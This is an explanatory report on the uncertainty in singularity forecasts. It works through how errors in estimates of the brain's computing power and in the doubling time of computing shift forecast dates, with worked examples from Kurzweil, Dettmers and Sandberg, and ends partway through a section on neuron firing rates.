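# Uncertainty in singularity forecasts: the brain's computing power and the growth rate of computing

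## Why a singularity forecast needs a brain estimate and a growth rate

A technological singularity is a predicted period in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too deep for people to foresee. Forecasters have given it dates from before 2000 to beyond 2100. Many of those dates come from one short calculation based on how much computing a human brain does and how fast computers improve. Nobody has measured the brain's computing directly, and estimates of how fast computers improve depend on the machines and the measure chosen.

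### One word for several events

The use of "singularity" for technical progress goes back to the 1950s, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, recalling a conversation with John von Neumann, wrote that ever faster technical progress seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history. The AI researcher Toby Walsh recounts this in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016).

The idea of a self-improving machine comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which later writers usually date to 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He thought it more likely than not that this machine would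 arrive within the twentieth century. Good (1962) describes a similar process in homelier terms. People build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spend more on one with that of a baby, educate it, teach it how it is constructed, and ask it to design a larger machine.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge treats superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity, however it arises. Computers might "wake up", either alone or as a network together with its users. People might couple themselves closely to machines, or biologists might improve the human brain. Vinge wrote that the old models would no longer apply after that, and that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

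In *The Singularity Is Near*, the 2005 book that made the idea popular, the inventor Ray Kurzweil described the singularity as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. In *A singularity q + a*, Kurzweil (2005) set the date at 2045 and said that the nonbiological intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence when he wrote. In his scheme, machines that only match people are a precursor to the singularity.

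One of these events could happen without the others. Walsh expected machines to surpass humans within 30 or 40 years but doubted that a singularity would follow, because being good at a task does not make a machine able to improve its own intelligence. Vinge imagined that very powerful hardware might never produce a superhuman mind. Enough of that hardware could still exceed all of humanity in raw calculation. Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* lists nine meanings of "singularity". It places Good under "intelligence explosion", Vinge under "prediction horizon" and Kurzweil under "accelerating change".

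Few of these authors mean a singularity in the mathematical sense. Walsh points out that a quantity growing as 2^t is finite at every moment, whereas 1/(1 − t) approaches infinity as t approaches 1 from below. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, describes a version that does reach infinity, which he calls the speed explosion. Suppose computers double in speed with every two years of research, and AI running on those computers takes over the research. The next doubling takes two years, the one after it takes one year, then six months, then three, so infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. Chalmers adds that the laws of physics would cut the series short.

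### The recipe

Intelligence has no agreed unit, so singularity forecasters measure computing power, which has several. They use the human brain as the benchmark because it is the only proven example of general intelligence. They estimate how many operations per second the brain performs, extend the historical curve of computer speed until it reaches that level, and add some years for writing the software. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the AI theorist Marcus Hutter (2012) described the belief behind the optimism of his day, which was that a single computer would have the raw power of a human brain in 20 to 30 years and that software would not lag far behind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) followed the same steps in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* and arrived at the first third of the twenty-first century.

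The rest of this report draws mainly on four forecasters. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, compared the retina with computer-vision programs and scaled the result up to the whole brain. Kurzweil extrapolated beyond brain-level hardware to his billionfold singularity. Tim Dettmers, a deep-learning researcher, replied to Kurzweil in a 2015 essay with a far higher brain estimate and slower computers. Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, forecast "transformative AI" rather than a singularity. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* describes this as AI that would bring a transition as large as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra also started from the brain's computing, but used it to estimate how much computing it would take to train such a system.

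### Operations, doublings and dollars

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one piece of arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point, such as 2.5 × 1.2. A computer's speed in FLOP/s is the number it does per second. The figures are large, so writers use powers of ten, such as 10¹⁶, which is a one followed by sixteen zeros, or ten quadrillion. Kurzweil counts "calculations per second" and Moravec counts MIPS, millions of instructions per second. These units are not quite the same as FLOP/s, but the difference is small compared with the disagreements about the brain's computing power.

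Kurzweil estimates the brain's computing power at about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and Dettmers estimates it at about 10²¹ FLOP/s. Their estimates differ by five orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100,000.

The doubling time is how long a measure of computing takes to double. Ten doublings multiply it by 1,024, or about three orders of magnitude, so one order of magnitude takes about 3.3 doublings. Kurzweil assumes a doubling about every year, which gives growth by a factor of a thousand in ten years, a million in twenty and a billion in thirty. If each doubling takes two years, growth by a factor of a thousand takes twenty years.

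Price-performance is the number of operations per second that a fixed sum buys. If $1,000 buys 10¹² FLOP/s this year and 2 × 10¹² next year, price-performance has doubled, even if the fastest computer is still the same machine. A government can also build a faster supercomputer by spending more, even if price-performance stays the same. Forecasters have used both price-performance and the speed of the fastest supercomputer, and the two reach the brain's computing power in different years.

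### The premise about computing power

This method works only if computing power is what limits AI. If human-level AI requires as much computing power as the brain has, the crossing point on the graph gives the earliest date it could arrive. If that much computing power is also nearly sufficient, human-level AI should arrive at roughly that date.

Many forecasters have thought that human-level AI requires hardware as powerful as a brain. Vinge thought it "probably foolish" to expect human-equivalent intelligence before then. He allowed one far-fetched exception, a mind that runs slowly on a weaker machine. He also expected so many false starts with the software that success would come only on hardware substantially more powerful than the brain. Kurzweil called hardware capacity "necessary but not sufficient", as quoted in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015). He expected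 brain scanning to supply the software in time.

Dettmers argues from evolution that general intelligence needs about as much computing as the brain. Brains use a lot of energy, so he reasons that natural selection must have optimised them ruthlessly, and he finds it naive to think that engineers will get the same result with much less computing. The argument is weaker than it looks, because a shortage of calories is a reason to expect a brain that saves energy, not necessarily one that saves operations. Dettmers also sees some truth in an objection he associates with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, that airplanes fly well without copying the intricacies of bird flight. He answers that nobody knows how much of the brain's detail a designer can leave out.

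Moravec is the main proponent of the bolder claim that AI follows close behind the hardware. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he argued that AI performance tends to improve at the same pace as the machines available to researchers. Cotra's framework also treats compute as a key bottleneck to progress, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI.

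Others reject the premise, for different reasons. John McCarthy, a founder of AI and Moravec's adviser, held that existing computers were already sufficient and that the field lacked theory. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that McCarthy joked the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec had come to the opposite view in the early 1970s, when he found his laboratory's mainframe far too slow for even simple stereoscopic vision in real time. If McCarthy was right, the year in which hardware matches the brain has no bearing on when human-level AI arrives. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Walsh quotes with approval, wrote that processing power "is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems." Chalmers holds that software is the biggest bottleneck and that hardware extrapolation is therefore a poor guide, but he still put the chance of human-level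 AI before 2100 above one half.

Two other philosophical objections are more fundamental. The physicist Roger Penrose argues that no computation can reproduce human thought. If he is right, no number of operations per second equals a brain, so the forecast has no valid brain estimate to use. The philosopher John Searle argues that even a perfect simulation of a brain might have no mind. His objection doesn't invalidate the forecast because, as Chalmers observes, systems that behave superintelligently would transform the world whether or not they understand anything.

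### Hardware parity, human-level AI and the singularity

The extrapolation directly gives the date of hardware parity, when a computer of a stated price or size reaches the brain estimate. Human-level AI also needs suitable software. The singularity needs a further event, which varies by author.

Kurzweil gives separate dates for brain-level hardware, human-level AI and the singularity. He expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁶ calculations per second around 2010 and a $1,000 computer to do so by 2020, with human-level AI by the end of the 2020s and the singularity in 2045. The last interval is long because he dates the singularity to when a year's new computers have a billion times the computing power of all living human brains. AI Impacts reconstructs the calculation. Kurzweil estimates that all living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second. On his figures, $1,000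 buys about 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s, and the world spends $10¹² a year on computing, enough for a billion such purchases. One year's new machines then match the computing power of all living human brains. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10²⁶ calculations per second, and a year's production has a billion times humanity's total.

AI Impacts objects that it is unclear why the events of the early 2030s would not already be disruptive enough to count as the singularity. Kurzweil answers that they would not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough, which is a judgement rather than a result of the calculation. Someone who set the threshold at equality with humanity could use the same curves to forecast a singularity more than a decade earlier. The threshold has also changed. The publisher's description of Kurzweil's later book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps the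 year 2045 but refers to a millionfold enhancement.

Chalmers divides the later stages more finely into AI, which is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++, which is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He allows for each step to take as long as decades.

Vinge left much less time between hardware parity and superhuman intelligence. He reports that most participants at a 1992 workshop on thinking machines accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware parity was ten to forty years away, or between 2002 and 2032. Vinge's own forecast for superhuman intelligence, 2005 to 2030, covers nearly the same years, although he expected the software to need hardware well past parity. If parity had come late in its range, his forecast would have left no time for the software.

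Disagreements between forecasts are hard to interpret if we confuse dates for different events. Dettmers concludes that a singularity in this century is unlikely, but the years he calculates (2037, 2053 or 2078, depending on the doubling time) are when the world's fastest supercomputer would reach hardware parity. Kurzweil's date for that event is about 2010, at least 27 years earlier. His 2020 date is for a $1,000 machine. Cotra's model instead estimates the probability that the computing required to build transformative AI would be attainable in a given year, according to Rose Hadshar's account, written with the Forecasting Research Institute.

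Dettmers says that Kurzweil's date rests on two estimates, the complexity of the brain and the growth of computing power, and he disputes both. He objects that Kurzweil counts neurons, connections and firing rates but leaves out much of the processing inside each neuron. He also objects that headline speeds overstate what computers achieve on practical work, where moving data is often the limit. Both objections are substantive, but his further argument that neuroscientists in 2005 had less than 1% of the knowledge of 2015 is not. He gets that figure by assuming that knowledge doubles every year or two, and even if it were true, it would not show how much of the new knowledge changes the count of the brain's operations.

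People disagreed about the brain's computing power before either man made his forecast. Vinge reports that at the 1992 workshop, a minority thought the largest computers of the day were within three orders of magnitude of the brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, and that computers might fall short by as much as ten orders of magnitude. If computers double in speed every year, a gap of three orders of magnitude takes about ten years to close, and a gap of ten takes about thirty-three.

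## How the date is calculated and how errors change it

A hardware forecast needs three numbers: the brain estimate, the speed of the computer from which the forecast begins, and the doubling time. Dividing the first by the second gives the gap. The forecaster counts how many doublings would close it and allows one doubling time for each:

date = starting year + doubling time × log₂(brain estimate ÷ starting point)

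The base-2 logarithm, log₂, gives the number of doublings needed. If a brain does 1,024 times as many operations per second as today's computer, log₂(1,024) is 10, so with a doubling time of two years, hardware parity is twenty years away.

The forecast date depends on the logarithm of the brain estimate, which reduces the effect of an error. If the brain's true computing power is ten times the estimate, computers need another 3.32 doublings to match it. That delays parity by about 3.3 years if computing doubles every year, 6.6 years if it doubles every two years and ten years if it doubles every three. The delay is the same whether the original gap between computers and the brain was two orders of magnitude or twelve. Overestimating the useful speed of today's computers tenfold likewise makes the forecast date 3.32 doubling times too early.

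The number of doublings left multiplies any error in the doubling time. If someone assumes eighteen months when the true figure is two years, the forecast date is half a year too early for each remaining doubling. The total error is two and a half years if five doublings remain, and more than ten years if twenty-one remain.

Estimates of the growth rate can easily differ enough to affect a forecast. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) fits a line through twelve large AI models from 2012 to 2026 and finds that the computing used to train them grew about 3.5-fold a year. This rate depends on which models are included, and leaving out one low outlier, the language model BERT-Large, raises it towards an earlier published estimate of 4.2-fold. By 2035, nine years after the data end, the two rates give amounts of training computing that differ by a factor of five.

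### Dettmers's three dates

Dettmers started from Tianhe-2, which topped the list of the world's fastest supercomputers when he wrote in 2015. He used its score of 0.58 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on a benchmark that makes processors communicate more, rather than its headline speed. He estimated the brain's computing power at 1.075 × 10²¹ FLOP/s by modelling neurons as small neural networks. That is about 1.85 million times the computer's figure, or 20.8 doublings, which he rounded to 21.

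His latest date assumes a doubling every three years, which is roughly how often the bandwidth of the networks linking processors doubles. At that rate, twenty-one doublings take 63 years and end in 2078. His middle date, 2053, assumes a doubling every 1.8 years, which he gives as the average over the previous sixty years.

The earliest date, 2037, is labeled only "Moore's Law", with no doubling time. It assumes 21 doublings in 22 years, or one every 1.05 years. Moore's law usually refers to the number of transistors on a chip doubling about every two years, which would put the date twenty years later, in 2057. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, gave one way to get from two years to one. He reasoned that every 24 months chips get twice as many transistors and the circuits also run twice as fast, so computing power quadruples, which is equivalent to doubling every year.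 Dettmers does not say whether he had this in mind.

His conclusion that a singularity is unlikely this century depends on the slowest of the three rates. Moving the date from 2078 to 2100 at three years per doubling takes a further 7.3 doublings, so the gap must be about 160 times larger than he calculated. He thinks this plausible because he regards his brain estimate as a lower bound and because deep learning runs more slowly on supercomputers than his benchmark suggests. He says that one omission, signals travelling backwards through the neuron, might almost double the brain's complexity, but even a full doubling would move the date only from 2078 to 2081. At his fastest rate, moving the date to 2100 would take another 60 doublings, or eighteen orders of magnitude, which is far more than any list of neglected biology could add.

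Lower brain estimates change Dettmers's result much more. Sharma calls the brain's processing rate the "most contested parameter" in his calculation and says published estimates range from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The table keeps Dettmers's computer and starting year of 2015, but varies the doubling time and the brain estimate, including Kurzweil's 10¹⁶.

| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Doublings needed | Doubling every 1.05 years | Every 1.8 years | Every 2 years | Every 3 years |
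|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 0.8 | 2016 | 2016 | 2017 | 2017 |
| 10¹⁶ | 4.1 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2027 |
| 10¹⁸ | 10.8 | 2026 | 2034 | 2037 | 2047 |
| 1.075 × 10²¹ | 21 | 2037 | 2053 | 2057 | 2078 |

If the brain estimate is 10¹⁵, the supercomputer of 2015 is less than one doubling short of a brain, so the growth rate hardly affects the date. With Dettmers's own figure, the choice of growth rate moves the date by 41 years. The brain estimate affects the date at every growth rate, but most when growth is slow. Raising it from 10¹⁵ to 10²¹ delays the date by 21 years in the fastest column and 61 in the slowest.

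### Kurzweil's accelerating curve

Kurzweil treats the doubling time of computing power as shrinking rather than constant. For his 2001 essay, he plotted the calculations per second that $1,000 bought on 49 calculators and computers of the twentieth century. Steady exponential growth makes a straight line on the logarithmic scale he used, but the points curved upwards. He estimated the doubling time at three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and one year by the time he wrote. This kind of growth, with a doubling time that keeps shrinking, is called double exponential.

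*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the mathematical appendix to Kurzweil's book, gives a reason for the pattern. It assumes that computing power, V, is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers, W. Better computers help people add to that knowledge, so W grows at a rate proportional to V, and therefore to W itself, which produces ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil then adds spending on computing, N, which also grows exponentially. W now grows at a rate proportional to N × V, so its percentage growth rate rises with spending, and W grows as an exponential of an exponential.

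The weak step is the assumption that knowledge grows in full proportion to computing power. If new ideas get harder to find, so that the growth of knowledge is proportional to N × V^a with a below 1, the equations settle into exponential growth with a constant doubling time, however fast spending rises. According to the appendix, its assumption is conservative because many innovations multiply one another's effects. But the appendix includes no measurement of a, so the case for acceleration has to come from the historical data.

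The formula fitted to those data gives S, the calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

The part of the exponent before the −11 grows by a factor of 3.4 each century, from 6 in 1900 to 20.4 in 2000. Subtracting 11 gives exponents of −5 and 9.4, so $1,000 bought 10⁻⁵ calculations per second in 1900, or one every 28 hours, and about 2.5 billion per second in 2000. The implied doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to 14 months in 2000, 11 months in 2023 and eight months in 2049.

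The formula reaches 10¹⁶ in about 2023. This is Kurzweil's estimate of the computing power needed for a simulation that reproduces what each region of the brain does. The appendix also gives 10¹⁹ for simulating the important nonlinear behaviour of every neuron and connection, which the formula reaches in about 2031. It reaches 10²¹, roughly Dettmers's estimate, in about 2037. Dettmers's earliest date is the same by coincidence, but it is for the world's fastest supercomputer, while the formula's date is for a $1,000 machine.

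A thousandfold underestimate of the brain's computing power therefore delays Kurzweil's date by about eight and a half years. He knew this and considered it a strength. In the 2001 essay he wrote that estimates higher or lower by orders of magnitude "only shift the prediction by a relatively small number of years." His estimate for the brain is 2 × 10¹⁶ in the essay and 10¹⁶ in the appendix, but both give 2023 because a factor of two shifts the date by less than a year on this curve. By 2005 he had estimated the delays from larger errors at about eight years for a factor of a thousand, fifteen for a million and twenty-one for a billion. The formula itself gives slightly longer delays.

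| Brain estimate too low by a factor of | Delay on Kurzweil's formula | Delay if computing doubles every year | Delay if it doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.6 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1 million | 16.4 years | 20 years | 40 years |
| 1 billion | 23.5 years | 30 years | 60 years |

The delays are short because the formula has computing doubling every 11 months by 2023, and doubling faster after that. If the doubling time stayed at 11 months, a thousandfold error in the brain estimate would delay the date by 9.1 years. The acceleration after 2023 shortens that delay by only half a year, but it shortens the delay from a billionfold error by nearly four years. Each extra order of magnitude takes less time than the one before, so the date depends on the logarithm of the logarithm of the brain estimate. Even enormous disagreements about the brain therefore change the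 date by only a decade or two.

That robustness depends on the strong claim that growth in computing keeps accelerating. In 2005 the formula gives about 5 × 10¹⁰ calculations per second for $1,000 and a doubling time of 13.6 months. If the doubling time had stayed at 13.6 months, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ in 2025, only two years later than on the accelerating curve. But it would buy 10²⁶, the level Kurzweil needs for the singularity, in 2063 instead of 2049. With a doubling every two years from 2005, the dates become 2040 and 2107. A forecaster who doubts the acceleration therefore has to consider errors in both the growth rate and the estimate of the brain's computing power. Whether growth did accelerate can be checked against the historical record.

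The formula's starting point also depends on which calculations are counted. Kurzweil's figures from 2000 onwards count the simple calculations in a neural network's connections, which he took to be at least 100 times cheaper than a conventional processor's calculations. He estimated that this factor equalled about six years of progress at the rate of the time. Counting ordinary processor operations instead would therefore make the date about six years later, even with the same estimate of the brain's computing power.

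### Where 2045 comes from

Kurzweil's curve gets very steep, but it is finite in every year. The appendix also considers steeper laws. If knowledge grew at a rate proportional to its own square, or to any power above 1, it would become infinite at a definite date. Kurzweil finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, and he thinks the data fit a double exponential better. The curve alone therefore does not determine the date 2045. To date the singularity, he has to choose a level of computing and find the year in which the curve reaches it.

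Kurzweil dates the singularity to the year when newly built machines have a billion times the computing power of all human brains. He puts spending on computing at $10¹² a year, so each $1,000 must buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. According to the formula, this happens in about 2049.

On the same formula, $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ calculations per second in about 2026, enough for the machines made that year to equal humanity's computing power. Requiring them to exceed it a billionfold raises the figure to 10²⁶ and delays the date by about 23 years. A thousandfold threshold would give 2034, a millionfold one 2042 and a trillionfold one 2055.

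Dettmers's estimate of the brain's computing power is five orders of magnitude above Kurzweil's. Putting it into the formula delays hardware parity by 14 years but the singularity by only ten, to 2059, because computing power is growing faster by then. So if Kurzweil is right about growth, the singularity still comes well within this century even if Dettmers is right about the brain. They disagree about whether it will come this century mainly because they disagree about how fast computing will grow.

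The book's main text does not follow the formula exactly. In the reconstruction by AI Impacts, $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s and 10²⁶ by the mid-2040s. That is thirty doublings in roughly thirteen years, or about one every five months, which is faster than the formula's rate at any time before 2049. It also starts several years later than the formula does. In the questions and answers he published with the book, Kurzweil says that by 2030 $1,000 of computing will be about a thousand times as powerful as a brain. That is 10¹⁹ calculations per second, a hundred times the main text's figure for about the same time. The main text also has spending rise from $10¹¹ a year to $10¹² by 2030, while the appendix has it at about $10¹² already. These gaps are small on a curve this steep, where a factor of ten shifts the date by two or three years, but 2045 is better read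 as a rounded judgement than as the output of a calculation.

AI Impacts, which finds no clear reason for the billionfold threshold, allows that it might serve as an upper bound, a point by which something disruptive should already have happened. Its other objections concern the steps of the argument:

- Kurzweil compares humanity with the machines built in one year, when he should compare it with all the machines in use. AI Impacts expects the difference to be small, and the arithmetic bears this out. If output doubles every year, all the machines ever built have at most twice the power of the latest year's, which is one doubling.
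- Machines have some advantages over brains, such as accuracy and the ability to run constantly at full capacity. It does not follow that a given machine is better overall.
- Kurzweil argues that the software will develop quickly but does not express its progress in years, so nobody can check whether it would be ready when the hardware is.

The software objection is the most damaging because the formula puts no limit on how long software could delay the date. A mistake about stocks of hardware changes the date by a year at most.

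### Combining the two errors

So far one input has varied at a time. To combine them, let G be the gap in orders of magnitude and g the growth of computing in orders of magnitude per year. The time to hardware parity is then

T = G / g

If the errors in G and g are small and independent, their relative sizes combine by squares:

(error in T / T)² ≈ (error in G / G)² + (error in g / g)²

If the gap is 5 ± 2 orders of magnitude and computing grows by 0.2 ± 0.05 orders of magnitude a year, doubling about every eighteen months, the central estimate for T is 25 years. The ± figures are standard deviations. The relative errors of 40% for the gap and 25% for growth combine to 47%, so T is 25 ± 12 years. Most of this error comes from the gap, which alone would produce an error of ten years, compared with about six from the growth rate alone.

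The "± 12" understates how late parity could come, because a symmetrical margin suggests that large errors are equally likely in either direction. The gap is divided by the growth rate, g, so lowering g delays parity by more than raising it by the same amount brings parity forward. With a gap of 5, raising g from 0.2 to 0.25 brings parity forward by five years, while lowering it to 0.15 delays parity by more than eight. At 0.1 the delay is 25 years. If both inputs follow a normal distribution, the median is still 25 years, but the middle 80% of outcomes runs from 12 to 44 years, and one outcome in twenty is later than 52.

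The size of the gap determines which input matters more. In this example, the uncertainty about the brain's computing power contributes ten years whatever the gap is, because two orders of magnitude take ten years at 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. The uncertainty about the growth rate contributes 1.25 years for each order of magnitude in the gap. The two contributions are equal when the gap is eight orders of magnitude, and the growth rate matters more when the gap is larger.

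As computers improve, uncertainty about the growth rate contributes less error to the date, while uncertainty about the brain contributes as much as before. When the estimated gap has shrunk to 2 ± 2, growth contributes only two and a half years of error and the brain still contributes ten. The small-error formula also breaks down at that point, because part of the gap's distribution lies below zero. If the distribution is normal, there is about a 16% chance that computers have already passed the brain without anyone being able to tell.

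The faster computing power grows, the less an error in the brain estimate changes the date. At Dettmers's slowest rate, 0.1 orders of magnitude a year, an error of two orders of magnitude moves the date by twenty years. At 0.4 a year, near the pace of Kurzweil's formula in the late 2030s, the same error moves it by five. This partly explains why Dettmers devotes most of his essay to neurons and Kurzweil can dismiss a thousandfold error.

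Adding the squares also assumes that the errors are independent, and sometimes they are not. Someone who measures computers by practical rather than headline speed gets a lower starting point and may well get slower growth too, as Dettmers did, and both push the date later. If the two errors in the example always went together in this way, they would add directly, to 65% instead of 47%, or about 16 years. When Sharma converts the world's computing into a number of brains, he gives an uncertainty of at least one order of magnitude for the brain's speed and about one for the share of computing that runs AI. He puts the joint uncertainty at 1.5 to 2 orders of magnitude. Adding the squares gives 1.4 and adding directly gives 2, so his range roughly spans the results for independent and fully linked errors.

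### Sandberg's simulation of brain emulation

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, worked through a fuller version of this problem for whole brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain in enough detail to run a working copy of it on a computer. His Monte Carlo model drew each uncertain input at random from a stated range, calculated the result, and repeated this to generate 100,000 scenarios.

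Each scenario starts with the level of detail that an emulation needs, which determines how much computing power it requires. Sandberg centres this level on the detailed electrical behaviour of neurons and lets it vary by about one level either way, towards coarser models or towards individual molecules. The project's computing budget is between $1 million and $1 billion, with each order of magnitude equally likely. For the growth of computing, he repeatedly draws random samples from historical data and fits an S-shaped curve to each, so that growth eventually levels off at a height that varies between scenarios.

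Emulation also requires two other technologies. Sandberg assumes that serious research on scanning begins within thirty years and then takes about ten more, give or take ten. Neuroscientists must also learn to turn a scan into a running model, and Sandberg gives this a much wider spread, with a standard deviation of thirty years. Emulation becomes possible when the last of the three (hardware, scanning and neuroscience) is ready.

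With computing data compiled by Koh and Magee, the median date is 2064, and only 2.4% of the probability falls before 2040. Sandberg also ran the model with an older data set by the economist William Nordhaus, and with a plain exponential curve instead of the S-shaped one. The dates in the table cover only the scenarios in which emulation arrives.

| Computing curve | First quarter of arrivals by | Half by | Three quarters by | Hardware never good enough |
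|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-shaped, Koh and Magee data | 2053 | 2064 | 2080 | 20% |
| S-shaped, Nordhaus data | 2047 | 2059 | 2074 | 51% |
| Plain exponential | 2101 | 2115 | 2129 | none, given enough time |

The median dates count only the scenarios in which emulation arrives. In 51% of the scenarios based on the Nordhaus data, computers never become good enough, so the chance of emulation by any date is below one half, even though the median is five years earlier than with the Koh and Magee data. Counting the failures in the Koh and Magee scenarios moves the date of even odds from 2064 to the 2070s or just before.

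An error in the computing requirement does not always move the date. Hardware is the last technology to arrive in 56% of the main scenarios, and in those a higher requirement means a later emulation. Neuroscience is last in another 35% and scanning in 8%, and in those scenarios sufficiently powerful computers already exist by then. Sandberg's scenarios where emulation arrives early therefore include quite different computing requirements. In some, a crude emulation is enough, while in others the project was well funded or computers improved unusually fast.

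The choice of curve changes the date the most. Replacing the S-shaped curve with an exponential moves the median 51 years later, while the middle half of the main forecast covers 27 years. The exponential gives a later date even though it has no ceiling, because a single exponential follows the slower average growth of the whole historical record. The S-shaped curve can follow the faster growth after 2000 before it levels off.

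The S-shaped fits are also very uncertain far from the data. For 2100, their 90% range runs from 1.3 × 10⁹ to 3.0 × 10⁴⁶ million instructions per second per dollar, a spread of 37 orders of magnitude. At the top of that range, a dollar would buy more computing than the roughly 10⁵⁰ bits per second that Sandberg cites as a physical limit for a kilogram of matter. He says the predictions need "a great deal of salt" and that the model mostly combines his own guesses. The model is useful because anyone can change a guess and see how the predictions change.

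The economist Robin Hanson disputed one of those guesses in Overcoming Bias' *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, a reply to an earlier version of the paper that used the Nordhaus data. He pointed out that its curves show the cost of computing approaching a permanent floor by about 2040, when emulating a brain would still cost far more than growing one. He could believe that costs would fall more slowly, but not that they would soon stop falling permanently. He also objected to the paper's assumption that the money available to a project never grows, as if the economy had stopped growing too.

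The first objection is a good reason to distrust the 51% of scenarios in which hardware never suffices, but not a reason to expect emulation sooner. The exponential curve, which Sandberg added in a later version, has no floor and gives the latest dates of all. The floor mainly affects whether the hardware arrives, and the slope of the curve affects when. Hanson's point about money does favour earlier dates, because a project with ten times the budget can meet ten times the computing requirement in the same year.

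## Estimating the brain's computing power by counting its parts

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and sends out its own. Its inputs arrive mostly on dendrites, thin branching fibres that lead to the cell body. When the voltage in the cell body gets high enough, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that runs down another fibre, the axon, towards other neurons. The junction where an axon meets the next neuron is a synapse. A spike arriving there usually releases neurotransmitters, chemicals that raise or lower the next neuron's voltage. Some synapses have a stronger effect than others, and the brain learns partly by adjusting these strengths.

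An artificial neural network does something similar with arithmetic. It multiplies each input by a weight, a number that stands for the strength of the connection, and adds up the results. This suggests a way to count the brain's operations, which is to assign some amount of arithmetic to each signal that crosses a synapse:

operations per second = neurons × synapses per neuron × signals per second × operations per signal

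Researchers can measure the first three factors at least roughly. The last depends on how much of a neuron's inner workings a computer would have to reproduce, which nobody knows. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the brain's computing power in four ways. The first, modelling the brain's mechanisms, gave a range of roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

### Neurons and synapses

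The number of neurons is the best known of the four factors, although it is less certain than its usual value suggests. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) lists published figures ranging from 3 billion in 1895 to 1 trillion in 1981. Around 1991, writers settled on 100 billion, with no clear study behind the number. In 2009, the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues used a better method, in which they turned brain tissue into a uniform suspension of cell nuclei and counted the neurons in a sample. They found an average of 86 billion neurons in four men's brains, and more than 3,000 papers have cited their study.

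Goriely, a mathematician, objects that four brains are too few to fix the average so precisely at 86 billion neurons. The 95% confidence interval from those data runs from 73 to 99 billion. A second group used the same technique on the brains of five women aged 71 to 84 and found an average of 67 billion, with an interval of 61 to 73 billion. The women were older and their brains lighter, but Goriely does not think either fact explains the difference. Roberto Lent, who led the second study, defended the 86 billion figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025). He stressed how hard this research is to do on human brains after death, and he too recommended using the number with caution.

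The dispute hardly affects a singularity forecast, because the ends of the range, 61 and 99 billion, differ by a factor of 1.6, which is less than one doubling of computing power.

The large differences between neurons matter more. According to *The evolution of human-type consciousness*, the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has two-thirds of the brain's neurons in about an eighth of its volume. The neocortex, the folded outer layer, has only about a fifth of the neurons in four-fifths of the volume. Most neurons in the cerebellum are tiny granule cells. Dettmers puts their input synapses at about 15 each, compared with 5,000 to 15,000 for most neurons in the cerebrum, which includes the neocortex.

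Estimates of the brain's synapses often multiply the number of synapses per neuron in the cortex by the number of neurons in the whole brain. With 10,000 synapses for each of 86 billion neurons, the total is nearly 10¹⁵. Direct counts give a lower total. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* cites a study of five young men that found an average of 164 trillion synapses in the neocortex, or about 9,500 per neuron if the neocortex has a fifth of the brain's neurons. The cerebellum has about 100 million very large neurons called Purkinje cells, which add 10 trillion synapses if each has 100,000. Together these come to about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ synapses, or 2,000 per neuron averaged over the whole brain, though this total leaves out some regions.

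The definition of "synapses per neuron" can also cause a factor-of-two error. Every synapse joins two neurons, so *On human nanoscale synaptome* multiplies neurons by synapses per neuron and then halves the result. Halving is correct if the number per neuron includes both incoming and outgoing synapses, but it makes the total too low if the number includes only incoming ones.

### How often neurons fire

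Early estimates assumed that a neuron fires around 200 times per second. Some neurons can fire that fast, but the brain does not have enough energy for the average neuron in the cortex to do so.

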